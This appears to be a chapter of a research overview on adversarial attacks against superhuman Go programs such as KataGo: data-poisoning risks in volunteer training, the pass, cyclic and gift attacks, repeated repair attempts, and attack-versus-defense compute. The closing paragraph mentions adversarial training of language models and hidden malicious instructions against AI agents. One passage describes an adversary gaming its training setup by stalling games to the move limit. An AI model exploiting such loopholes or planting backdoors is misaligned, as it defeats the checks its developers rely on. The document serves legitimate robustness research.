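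KataGo's developers ask contributors to verify an email address, and they display the contributor's username on each game. They stop accepting games from outdated versions of the software and ask volunteers to report anything unusual so they can avoid training on bad data. Bad data can also come from accidents, and in June 2025 the developers released an update to reduce the chance of numerical errors that could crash the program or bias the data. The public instructions don't describe any automatic checks on uploaded games, though the server may well make some.

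A server can easily replay a game to confirm that every move was legal and that the recorded winner won. The search probabilities are harder to verify, because the server would have to repeat much of the search that volunteers' computers were meant to do.

In April 2026, the project also began generating self-play games with a strong network from an outside contributor and the company ZhiziGo, and it accepted the additional data used to train that network. An attacker could exploit either uploaded games or donated networks, but that possibility isn't evidence that anyone has. The experiments on Atari games and simulated robots don't show how much tampering it would take to plant a backdoor in a Go program, where the trigger would have to be an arrangement of stones that an opponent could bring about during a game.

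### What self-training protects against

Self-training does prevent one kind of poisoning. An attacker cannot use doctored human games to poison an agent that never learns from human games. Go offers some further protection, because the program that applies the rules and determines the winner is short enough to check thoroughly. A physics simulator is far larger and harder to check. Developers who discover tampering can also replace the compromised part and generate new experience, although they have to repeat the training.

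These protections depend on the software, the computers and any outside contributions being trustworthy. They do not address weaknesses that arise without tampering. Gleave and colleagues did not interfere with the training of the agents they attacked, and a complete audit of that training would have found no trigger.

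## KataGo, a superhuman Go program, beaten by very weak play

Gleave had expected programs that search ahead to be much harder to beat than the simulated robots. Wang and colleagues, including Gleave, chose KataGo because it looked unusually hard to beat. It was the strongest Go program available to the public, and if an adversary could beat it, many weaker systems were probably vulnerable too. The team trained two adversaries that beat KataGo but lose to novices. One gets KataGo to pass too early, and the other captures a large ring of its stones.

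### The rules that matter here

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 × 19. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty removes the whole group from the board.

Cohen explains in *The weakness of AI Go programs* that nobody can capture a group that surrounds two separate empty regions, because the opponent would have to fill both at once but places only one stone at a time. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group that can't avoid capture dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

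A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores a point for every stone on the board and every empty point that only their stones surround. White, who moves second, gets 6.5 extra points in compensation.

Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computers often play under Tromp–Taylor rules, which count the board as it stands. Suppose Black surrounds 60 empty points and one hopeless white stone. Human players would remove the stone and give Black 61 points. Under Tromp–Taylor rules, neither player scores the empty points unless Black captures the stone first, because the empty region touches both colors. The experiments used a version that removed such stones automatically, but only where the surrounding groups would survive even if their owner passed for the rest of the game.

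### Training against a frozen KataGo

KataGo learns through the AlphaZero loop of self-play, search and imitation. Wang and colleagues kept most of that loop but replaced one of the two players with a frozen copy of KataGo, a procedure they call victim-play. The other player, the adversary, learns only from positions in which it is about to move, because it is meant to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

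The search also had to change. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, since the opponent is the same program. An adversary that did this would expect KataGo to reply as the adversary would. In the modified search, the adversary still picks its own moves much as AlphaZero does. From a position x, it follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

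Here V(c) is the average estimated result of the continuations through that move, p(c) is the probability the adversary's network gives it, and S is the number of positions the search has examined from x or after c. The constant α sets how strongly the search favors moves it has rarely tried. On KataGo's turns, the search instead picks a move at random according to the probabilities KataGo's own network produces. Positions where KataGo is about to move don't count toward V or S unless the game has ended there.

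Suppose a trap wins 95% of the time if KataGo ignores it and 2% of the time if KataGo defends, and KataGo's network gives defending a 10% probability. The modified search values the trap at 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 2% = 85.7%. A normal search assumes the opponent will find the best reply, so it would eventually value the trap at 2% and choose another move.

This gray-box method predicts KataGo's replies without simulating its search, so it underestimates KataGo when search is on. The team also built a version that runs KataGo's full search for every predicted reply, but this multiplies the compute required by the number of visits KataGo makes, and they used it only in some tests.

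The adversary started from a random network, which would lose almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the team gave it easier opponents first. KataGo's developers publish networks from its whole training history, and the adversary moved on to a later one each time it won more than half its games. Once it reached the strongest network, the team raised KataGo's visits in steps. The adversary also learned from games it lost, because KataGo's training method has the network predict details such as who will own each point on the board.

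The adversary's network is small. Each evaluation takes about 0.7 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 33 billion for the KataGo network it played against.

### Making KataGo pass too early

The first attack targeted KataGo's strongest well-tested network, playing without search. Without search, KataGo is about as good as a top-100 European player. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor. Training KataGo took at least 15,881 days on the same measure, so the attack used at most 0.13% as much computation.

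The adversary secures a small territory in one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is much stronger. KataGo passes while the scattered stones are still there. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and KataGo gets no points for much of the area it seemed to control.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move in each game, its network predicted a better than 99.5% chance of winning and an average lead of 134.5 points, but KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. Near the end of these games, the adversary's network predicted the final score with a typical error of about 2 points, while KataGo's was off by more than 220. A neural network can therefore learn to evaluate such boards. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's had not, because these games differ greatly from its self-play games.

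The mistake was easy to provoke. A program that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against the same network, largely because of White's extra points. An older KataGo network without search lost every game to an opponent that chose random legal moves, a worse result than the simulated runner had against its random opponent. A little search fixed most of this, since none of the simple programs did well once KataGo made four visits per move, and the trained adversary couldn't beat it at 32 visits.

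### Whether the scoring rule is to blame

Many Go players would say that KataGo won these games, because people would have removed the scattered stones. On this view, the adversary exploited a quirk of computer scoring rather than a weakness in KataGo's play. People would also have removed such stones in the game that AlphaZero lost by passing against Timbers and colleagues' program.

Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the rule that made it lose. It trains under several sets of rules, and the network receives the current rules as part of its input. Their version of Tromp–Taylor was at least as common in training as any other. KataGo has optional features for games against people, including one that encourages it to pass when the game is practically over, but the researchers had switched these off.

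The reply is correct, although "at least as common" makes these rules sound more common in training than they were. David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimated their share of the training data at a few percent, or perhaps 10% to 20% if one ignores differences that shouldn't matter here. KataGo did make a mistake under the rules in force, but this is weak evidence about its ability at Go as people play it.

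The researchers found a better answer by blocking the mistake and attacking again. They changed KataGo's code so it could pass only when all its remaining moves were inside its own permanently safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The patch barely affected KataGo's strength, since the patched program won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both made 2,048 visits per move.

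The patch created a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever plays first loses stones. The right move is to pass, but the patched KataGo wasn't allowed to pass in these positions. One adversary, which started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up these standoffs and beat the patched version, but it lost to the original version. Another adversary, which started from a random network, found a strategy that works against both versions.

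### Capturing a ring of stones

This strategy, the cyclic attack, captures a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a loop. An expert player on the team analyzed a typical game in which KataGo used 1,600 visits per move. KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square block of stones that was dead by normal standards. KataGo's stones formed a ring around the block. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring, using the block as part of the trap.

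KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. It played elsewhere and lost the ring. In most games of this kind, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more slowly.

The table gives the adversary's results with 600 visits per move.

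| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at around 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. The 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%, but even 58% would be remarkably high for such a weak player.

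*Adversarial policies in Go* shows eight sample games against KataGo with 10 million visits, all decided by large margins. The adversary won six of them by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives away most of the board to set up the capture, so it loses heavily when the attempt fails.

Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Much of that went into running KataGo's searches in the later stages, when KataGo used up to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo played in its own training. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Even that is far more computation than a casual player could run, but nobody has to repeat it once the strategy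 is known.

After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo playing without search. It gave up most of the board and then captured one huge group that was short of liberties. This worked less well against a very early KataGo network, apparently because that network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the group. Rings became the adversary's usual method only after about 270 million steps. It didn't start winning consistently against KataGo with thousands of visits until near 500 million steps, when its traps had become longer.

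### Why more search does not solve the problem

With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake, so the attack's success depends on how far KataGo can look ahead. The team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each that KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

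Those games came from an earlier adversary, whose training opponents had made at most 256 visits. The final adversary trained against much deeper search, and its traps take more moves to complete. In samples of 25 games each, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand against the final adversary, compared with 6.4 against the earlier one. The researchers also tested five positions from games in which the final adversary beat KataGo at a million visits, and in all five KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

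Search relies on the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates a ring of stones as safe when it can no longer be saved, the search has to look ahead almost to the capture to detect the error. An adversary that trains against deep search can learn to set up captures that are more moves away.

The adversary's own search has a similar limitation. In four of the ten losses that the expert examined, the adversary could have captured the ring but didn't do so in time. In some of these positions, its search had simulated KataGo without lookahead and predicted that it wouldn't defend, so the capture didn't seem urgent. When the adversary used KataGo's full search to predict the replies, it found the right move.

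### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu has suggested that KataGo judges a ring-shaped group to be very safe because it counts the same liberties several times. A network like KataGo's processes the board in layers, each of which combines information from neighboring points, so information about a liberty passes along a large group step by step. In a ring, this information can travel all the way around, and the liberty will be counted again if the network doesn't detect the repetition.

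Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this inside the network by comparing nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the color of one stone breaks the ring. This changes the score by at most one point and doesn't affect the best moves or the fate of any group, yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently. The clearest difference inside the network was in the 26th layer, which has 256 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board. Two or three of these channels responded differently across the entire board.

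The same channels stood out when the researchers compared this network with a later one whose training included ring positions. Moving a stone in a ring that was already broken didn't affect these channels, so they seem to respond specifically to rings.

These comparisons cover only a few positions, and they show where the network responds to a ring, not why it gets the evaluation wrong. The error may begin in an earlier layer. A more direct test would have been to alter the channels and see whether KataGo's evaluation improved, but the researchers didn't do this. The paired boards are still evidence against the idea that these positions are too complicated for KataGo, because breaking the ring changes its evaluation without making the position any simpler. They also fit David Wu's explanation, though they don't test whether the network counts liberties more than once.

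### Other programs and human players

The adversary also beat programs it had never played. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than theirs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs. A weaker version of ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

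A person was much better at transferring the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the strategy without a computer's help. The player builds a group for the program to surround, then surrounds the resulting ring and secures the capture before the program defends. The player must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

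*Human games*, a page on the researchers' website, records the results. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo then the strongest program available on the online Go server KGS. In the remaining game the capture succeeded, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

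Pelrine then won even after giving JBXKata005 a handicap of nine stones, meaning that the program had nine stones on the board before Pelrine's first move. With that advantage, a top professional would win virtually every game against any opponent. Other people have since used the attack against the strong programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

Several separately developed programs share the weakness, which suggests a common cause rather than an accident of KataGo's training. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all learned by similar self-play and use similar networks, so the cause could be either the games they practiced on or the design of the networks.

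Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go, beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. He also beat the cyclic adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. In more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server, the cyclic adversary ranked at around 17 kyu, a novice's level. In the games against Wang, the adversary's search predicted KataGo's replies instead of a person's. This may have weakened its play, but the researchers doubt that it would otherwise have won much more often.

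KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to practice and analyze their games. The researchers knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. They learned of the problem with rings only because the adversary found it, which is a good reason to test a program with trained adversaries as well as skilled users.

### A two-stone handicap in 2026

People who play strong, ordinary Go still find KataGo extremely hard to beat. In July 2026, it played a three-game series in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose two stones because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and he thought three would give him the advantage.

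Shin beat KataGo 2-1 without using anything like the cyclic attack. He lost the first game after an unusual early move by KataGo made his preparation useless. IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) reports that his estimated chance of winning briefly exceeded 99% before a mistake in one corner. He won the second game by 4.5 points. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he followed a standard opening sequence for more than 50 moves without an error and later won a fight in the center. In the third game he concentrated on territory and won by 11.5 points.

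The time limits favored Shin, who had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move on four consumer graphics cards, according to 羅 (2026), in *擊敗圍棋AI改寫歷史！韓棋手申真諝「3戰逆轉勝」*. But KataGo could reportedly examine about 26,000 variations in that time, far more than it needs to be superhuman. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, so the result was better than many had expected. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with two stones.

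Shin also said that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, which may be because of how it searches. A normal search assumes that the opponent will reply about as well as KataGo would, so it gives a low rating to gambles that work only if the opponent blunders. Wang and colleagues removed that assumption from their adversary, which then learned to take gambles that rely on mistakes KataGo actually makes.

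A column in a Korean newspaper, Kyunghyang Shinmun's *[여적]신공지능*, reports that few professionals had held out against KataGo in practice games, even with three handicap stones. It also says nobody had beaten an AI at Go since Lee Sedol won one game against AlphaGo in 2016, which overlooks Pelrine and the people who copied the cyclic attack.

Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, reportedly said in an August 2026 livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by pretending to be hopeless at the game. The source is 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a post that a user uploaded to a Chinese news site, so the exact wording may be unreliable. According to the post, Ke said that researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones, that people had then found they could do the same, and that the method works even when the AI has a nine-stone handicap. These details closely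 match the cyclic attack, so he was probably describing it.

Pelrine's strategy follows a definite plan, so the post is misleading when it presents the method as chaotic play that gradually wears the program down. Opponents that played at random won almost no games once KataGo had a few visits per move. Ke also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo, which won all three of their games in 2017, if he had known about the weakness. AlphaGo may well have had the same weakness, but DeepMind never released the program, so outsiders can't check.

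### Is strong play in Go nearly transitive?

The cyclic adversary loses to novices, but it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals, in nearly every game at 4,096 visits. Czarnecki and colleagues argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. If so, the adversary should have no chance against KataGo.

Elo ratings, a common measure of strength in Go and chess, assume that results are transitive. A lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for every loss, and a 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of roughly 620 points. Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's rating at about 4,500 with 512 visits, and it is higher with 4,096. The adversary's rating would therefore have to be above 5,100, compared with 3,845 for the best human player, and the rating of Tony Wang, a novice who beat the adversary, would have to be higher still.

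Ratings probably predict most results among professionals and ordinary Go programs, so one could fairly limit the argument to games between skilled players, and the adversary isn't skilled. But with that limit, the argument is much less useful as a reason to trust KataGo, because an attacker is free to play badly.

KataGo may also be much further from perfect play than its record suggests. A perfect player can't lose to a novice from a fair starting position, so cycles of this kind must disappear at the highest level of play. This argument may not apply to existing programs, because nobody knows how close to perfect they are. Pelrine's win with a nine-stone handicap suggests that they are far from perfect, at least in ring positions.

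### Whether KataGo is superhuman

The estimates of KataGo's strength depend on transitivity, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't test their KataGo network against top professionals. Instead, they started from ELF OpenGo's 20 wins over professionals and added up the rating differences between one program and the next. KataGo is still superhuman in ordinary games, and Shin's series is more direct evidence of this. Shin, the best player in the world, had studied KataGo for months. He thought he had no chance in an even game, and he lost one of the three games in which he had a two-stone handicap.

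Pelrine's wins count even though a computer found the strategy, because a win in Go counts no matter where the player learned the winning idea. Shin prepared with computers too, but what he learned makes him stronger against everyone, while the cyclic attack is useful only against opponents that misjudge rings. The 2022 KataGo network was not superhuman if the word means that no human could beat it in an even game. Later networks have practiced on ring positions, and whether they are superhuman in this sense depends on how well they hold up against new attacks.

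## Three attempts to repair Go programs

David Wu, KataGo's creator, began training the program to deal with rings of stones in December 2022, after Wang and colleagues disclosed the cyclic attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested networks trained this way. They also tried two other repairs. They put KataGo through nine rounds of training against newly found attacks, and they built a Go program on a different kind of neural network. Each repaired program lost more than half its games to at least one newly trained attacker, even with enough search to play at the level of top professionals or above.

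Making a program robust should be unusually easy in Go. Go programs are already far stronger than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and robustness doesn't have to reduce ordinary strength, because a perfect player would have both. Image classifiers, by contrast, may have to give up some accuracy to resist attacks. People also quickly learn to defend against cyclic attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring before the opponent can capture the ring.

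### Measuring robustness

Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways, because a program can do well on one measure and badly on another.

A program is human-robust if it makes no losing blunders that a person would avoid. The definition uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of KataGo's moves to a player of ordinary skill. If that player, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally turn a loss into a win, KataGo is not human-robust. The observer chooses the moves because the player can't be expected to know in advance where KataGo will go wrong. The win must be intentional to exclude lucky habits. For example, beginners often waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which happens to spoil a cyclic attack, but they drop the habit as they improve.

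Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an attacker that reaches a given win rate while using no more computation per move than the victim. Experiments can only give an upper limit, since someone may find an attack that needs less. For a 50% win rate, robustness is at most the computation used to train the victim, because a copy of the victim would win half the games. An attacker who can copy the victim's weights doesn't need to train anything. The researchers therefore assume the attacker can query KataGo's network but not copy it, although in reality anyone can download it.

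Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which the victim's results improve as it searches more. For comparison, the researchers measured how much extra search KataGo needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If KataGo needs more search to beat an attacker than to beat its own copy, searching is a poor remedy for the weakness the attacker exploits.

### Starting practice games from ring positions

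Wu's repair, begun in December 2022, was to start 0.08% of self-play games from positions he had written by hand, based on the original adversary's strategy. KataGo plays both sides, and the network learns from the result whether the ring survives. Wu later added positions that online players had found, and the share of games starting this way grew to a few tenths of a percent.

Such a small share can matter because large rings rarely occur otherwise. In the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online article about the attack, Wu estimated that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for other reasons. After two months of the new training, KataGo's evaluations had changed dramatically in many ring positions, though it was learning some arrangements more slowly than others.

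The retrained networks stopped losing to the original adversary. Researchers then trained that adversary further against the new networks. The table covers KataGo's networks from June 2022, before the repairs, to May 2024. The attackers of December 2023 and May 2024 both started from the May 2023 attacker, so the table gives each one's additional training as well as its total.

| KataGo network | Additional attacker training (GPU-days) | Attacker's total compute as a share of KataGo's | Attacker's wins, 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins, 65,536 visits |
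|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unrepaired | 2,223 (from scratch) | 10% | 97% | not given |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 13% | 47% | not given |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 293 | 9% | 75% | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than Wang and colleagues did, so the original attack comes to 10% of that compute here rather than 14%.

Each network faced a different attacker, so the rise in the attackers' win rates from 2023 to 2024 isn't evidence that KataGo was getting worse. The last attacker was better than the one before it. At 65,536 visits, it won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network, which it had not trained against, while the attacker that had trained against that network won 27%.

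Wu's method did remove particular attacks. In February 2024, he added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 network, one cyclic and one of a new kind. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the other attacker lost all 200 of its test games. But another 293 GPU-days of training, less than 1% of what KataGo had used, produced an attacker that won with a larger, oblong ring. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped because games against a deep-searching KataGo required too much computation.

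The repair also made search more useful. The original adversary still won most of its games against the unrepaired network at 10 million visits, while the December 2023 attacker's win rate against the repaired network fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. The repaired program still lost many games, even though the researchers estimate that it is superhuman at 64 visits.

### The gift attack

The attackers in the table were all developed from the original cyclic adversary, which may be why they all capture rings. To find a different kind of attack, Tseng and colleagues took an early version of that adversary, saved before it had learned to capture rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The new attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits. Its training used 6% as much compute as KataGo's.

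The attack depends on the superko rule, which prevents endless games by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier board position. KataGo places a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary captures both with a single stone. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but the rule forbids it because this would restore the board to how it looked before KataGo placed its stone. The adversary has arranged the position so that blocking the recapture brings one of its dead groups back to life, and KataGo loses the game.

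A person would not offer the stones. The mistake is odd because KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its input marks the moves they forbid. Offering the stones wouldn't have helped KataGo even without the rule. Superko very rarely affects who wins, so self-play probably provided little training signal for learning the exception. After the researchers told Wu about the attack, he checked older networks and found that they misjudged the same positions.

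Deeper search weakens the gift attack more than it weakens the best cyclic attacks, as might be expected of a trick that takes only three moves. The gift attack is also harder for people to copy. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, won a game against the December 2023 network when it made one visit per move, but *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that the technique requires more precision as KataGo searches more.

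During training, the adversary also learned to exploit the researchers' own setup. It dragged out many games with repeated captures until they reached the move limit, when the software scored the board as it stood. The adversary could be ahead at that point in a game it would lose if play continued. The researchers first counted these games as losses, which reduced their share from 59% to 22%. They then penalized them more than the heaviest possible defeat, and the stalling stopped.

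### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu's repair needs people to find and write down positions. Tseng and colleagues automated the process, starting with the unrepaired 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until KataGo's win rate stopped rising. They then froze this new version of KataGo and trained the adversary against it.

During training, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and 82% were ordinary self-play. KataGo learns from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so games against the adversary supplied about 10% of the data. In earlier trials, a share of at least 20% often seriously damaged KataGo's ordinary play, and a share of 5% or less slowed its learning.

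With 256 visits, each new version soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained against, although it rarely reached 100%. It also beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, probably because KataGo's training data still included games from every one of those rounds. One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* had instead expected this kind of training to cycle, with KataGo learning to guard against rings in one corner of the board while forgetting about the other corners.

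The adversaries kept winning by finding new kinds of ring. One put a very large group inside the ring, several used small groups, and the last used a compact diamond. A person who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat the others, but KataGo could not reliably apply what it learned about one attack to the next.

After the ninth repair, the researchers tested the final version against four opponents: the last adversary from the nine rounds, two new adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions, and the ordinary KataGo network from which the repairs had started.

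| Opponent | Compute as a share of the repaired version's | Wins, 512 visits | Wins, 4,096 visits | Wins, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last adversary | 26% | not given | 59% | 42% |
| Fresh attacker, "atari" | 5% | 81% | 4% | not given |
| Fresh attacker, "stall" | 9% | 91% | 5% | not given |
| Ordinary KataGo, 2022 | 77% | not given | 66% | not given |

The last row shows that the repair gave up some playing strength for robustness, though the two may not conflict in principle. When both versions searched 4,096 positions per move, the unrepaired network won two-thirds of the games by playing better Go, an advantage of about 115 rating points. At that level of search, an opponent could usually beat the repaired version by downloading the old network, without using an attack.

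The atari attacker is named after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leaves many of its own stones in atari while leading KataGo to build a ring that includes "bamboo joints", each made of two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. These are normally strong connections, because if one player enters the gap, the other can still connect through the remaining space. Eventually the attacker threatens to split a joint, and KataGo fills the gap, which removes the ring's last liberty. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing any of several stones instead. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, the first joint in one sample game appears at move 24 and the large ring by move 102.

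The stall attacker begins by passing several times. KataGo could sometimes win immediately by passing too, because White's extra points would decide the game, but one of its settings prevented this. Turning the setting off stops the attack when the attacker plays Black. The researchers think that training without the setting would have produced another cyclic attack instead.

Both fresh attackers took little compute to train, so by that measure the repaired KataGo is not very robust at 512 visits. But they almost never win at 4,096 visits, so more search is an effective defense against them. The last adversary is more worrying because it trained against KataGo at no more than 512 visits and still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

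It isn't clear whether the fresh attackers would eventually have learned to beat deeper searches. Their progress had stalled when the researchers stopped training them, but the original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. An adversary's starting point also seems to matter a great deal. One that started as a copy of KataGo showed no improvement against KataGo after 50 million training steps.

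### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu's explanation is that KataGo counts a ring's liberties more than once, partly because each layer of its convolutional network combines information only from neighboring points. Counting correctly would require keeping track of which points had already been counted, which is harder to learn.

A vision transformer instead divides the board into small patches, here two points by two, and every layer can combine information from patches any distance apart. If convolution caused the weakness, a Go program built on a transformer should not have it.

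Tseng and colleagues trained such a program from scratch, using only its own self-play games. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker for the same amount of computation. They estimate it plays about as well as the best humans when given 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer had the same weakness. The original adversary, which loses to amateurs and had never played the transformer, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11 × 11 board.

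The transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, and the adversary's additional training to attack it took 409 GPU-days, or 73% as much. Including its earlier training against KataGo, the adversary used more than four times as much computation as the transformer. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what causes the weakness, but it doesn't show that a fully trained transformer would be easy to attack.

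The result rules out convolution as a necessary cause, but not the rest of Wu's explanation, which is that large rings are too rare for the correct rule to be worth learning. A transformer may be better able to count a ring's liberties, but learning to do so would hardly have helped it in its own practice games. Wu had declined to predict the outcome, saying that it "could go either way".

Ju, Wu and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, using a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. This mixed network and a purely convolutional one each played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. But nobody retrained the adversary against the mixed network,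 and the repaired KataGo networks had also looked safe until someone retrained the adversary against them.

With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against copies of itself. However, both networks in Ju and colleagues' experiment learned from a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one still failed in most of the ring positions. Good players of any kind seldom build large rings, so human games may leave much the same gap in a program's training as self-play does. The networks were small and far weaker than today's KataGo, which limits what this comparison can show.

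### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks against newly trained attackers. The May 2024 network that Tseng and colleagues attacked was the last of its design. KataGo had already begun releasing a larger design that month, and it has since added still larger networks and some based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights but doesn't mention rings or attacks. KataGo's published ratings don't show how well the newer networks resist attacks, because they come from games between its own networks, none of which plays like an adversary. The May 2024 network had trained on ring positions for over a year, and an attacker still needed only 293 more GPU-days to beat it. The newer networks may have trained on these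 positions for much longer, which could have made them safer.

### Whether attack or defense has the advantage

The last adversary used 26% as much computation as the KataGo version it beat. That figure counts everything that went into the repaired network, including 21,681 GPU-days of ordinary training. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days used to repair KataGo. This second comparison favors the defender because it covers only the work of finding and fixing attacks.

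Defending against a known attack therefore takes relatively little compute. The fourth adversary took 1,195 GPU-days to train, and KataGo learned to beat it in 12. But the defender can't practice against an attack that nobody has found, and an attacker needs only one that works. A developer who wants to fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them therefore also has to search for new attacks.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, but they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. The nine rounds took about 600 GPU-days each on average, nearly all of it to train the adversary. At that rate, a hundred more rounds would take about 60,000 GPU-days, almost three times as much as KataGo's original training, and nobody knows whether that would be enough. The researchers want faster ways to find attacks, such as altering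 the network's internal activity directly instead of searching for moves that produce the same effect. They also propose training methods that use many different opponents, and defenses that keep learning during an attack.

The evidence that repairs add up to general protection is mixed. Against the final repaired version, the atari attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had managed against the unrepaired network. Nine rounds of practice with rings had not made it harder to find a new ring that worked against a shallow search. The repairs helped more at 4,096 visits, where the new attackers won at most 5% of games, compared with the original adversary's 97% against unrepaired KataGo. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, states that the new attacks needed more computation than the attack on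 undefended KataGo. That is true of the attackers that beat deep search, but the gift and atari attackers needed only 1,865 and 1,401 GPU-days, compared with 2,223 for the attack on undefended KataGo.

More attacks of the same kind would probably make KataGo safer against deep-searching play, but the results so far give little reason to expect attackers to run out of new rings soon. People don't need to see every variation because they understand what the variations have in common. None of the three repairs gave KataGo that understanding, and all the repaired programs fail the test of human robustness. Until a repaired program passes it, the attacker has the advantage against any version that doesn't change.

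Research on language models shows a similar contest between attack and defense. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacking model and a defending model together. After this training, the success rate of one automated method for eliciting harmful answers fell from 45.0% to 7.2%, and that of another fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests AI agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, using an attacker that adapts to whatever defense is in place. Its most robust defenses restrict where the agent may get the information it uses in its actions, rather than trying to recognize malicious text. Neither paper compares the computation spent on attack and defense, so the 18-to-1 ratio may be specific to Go.

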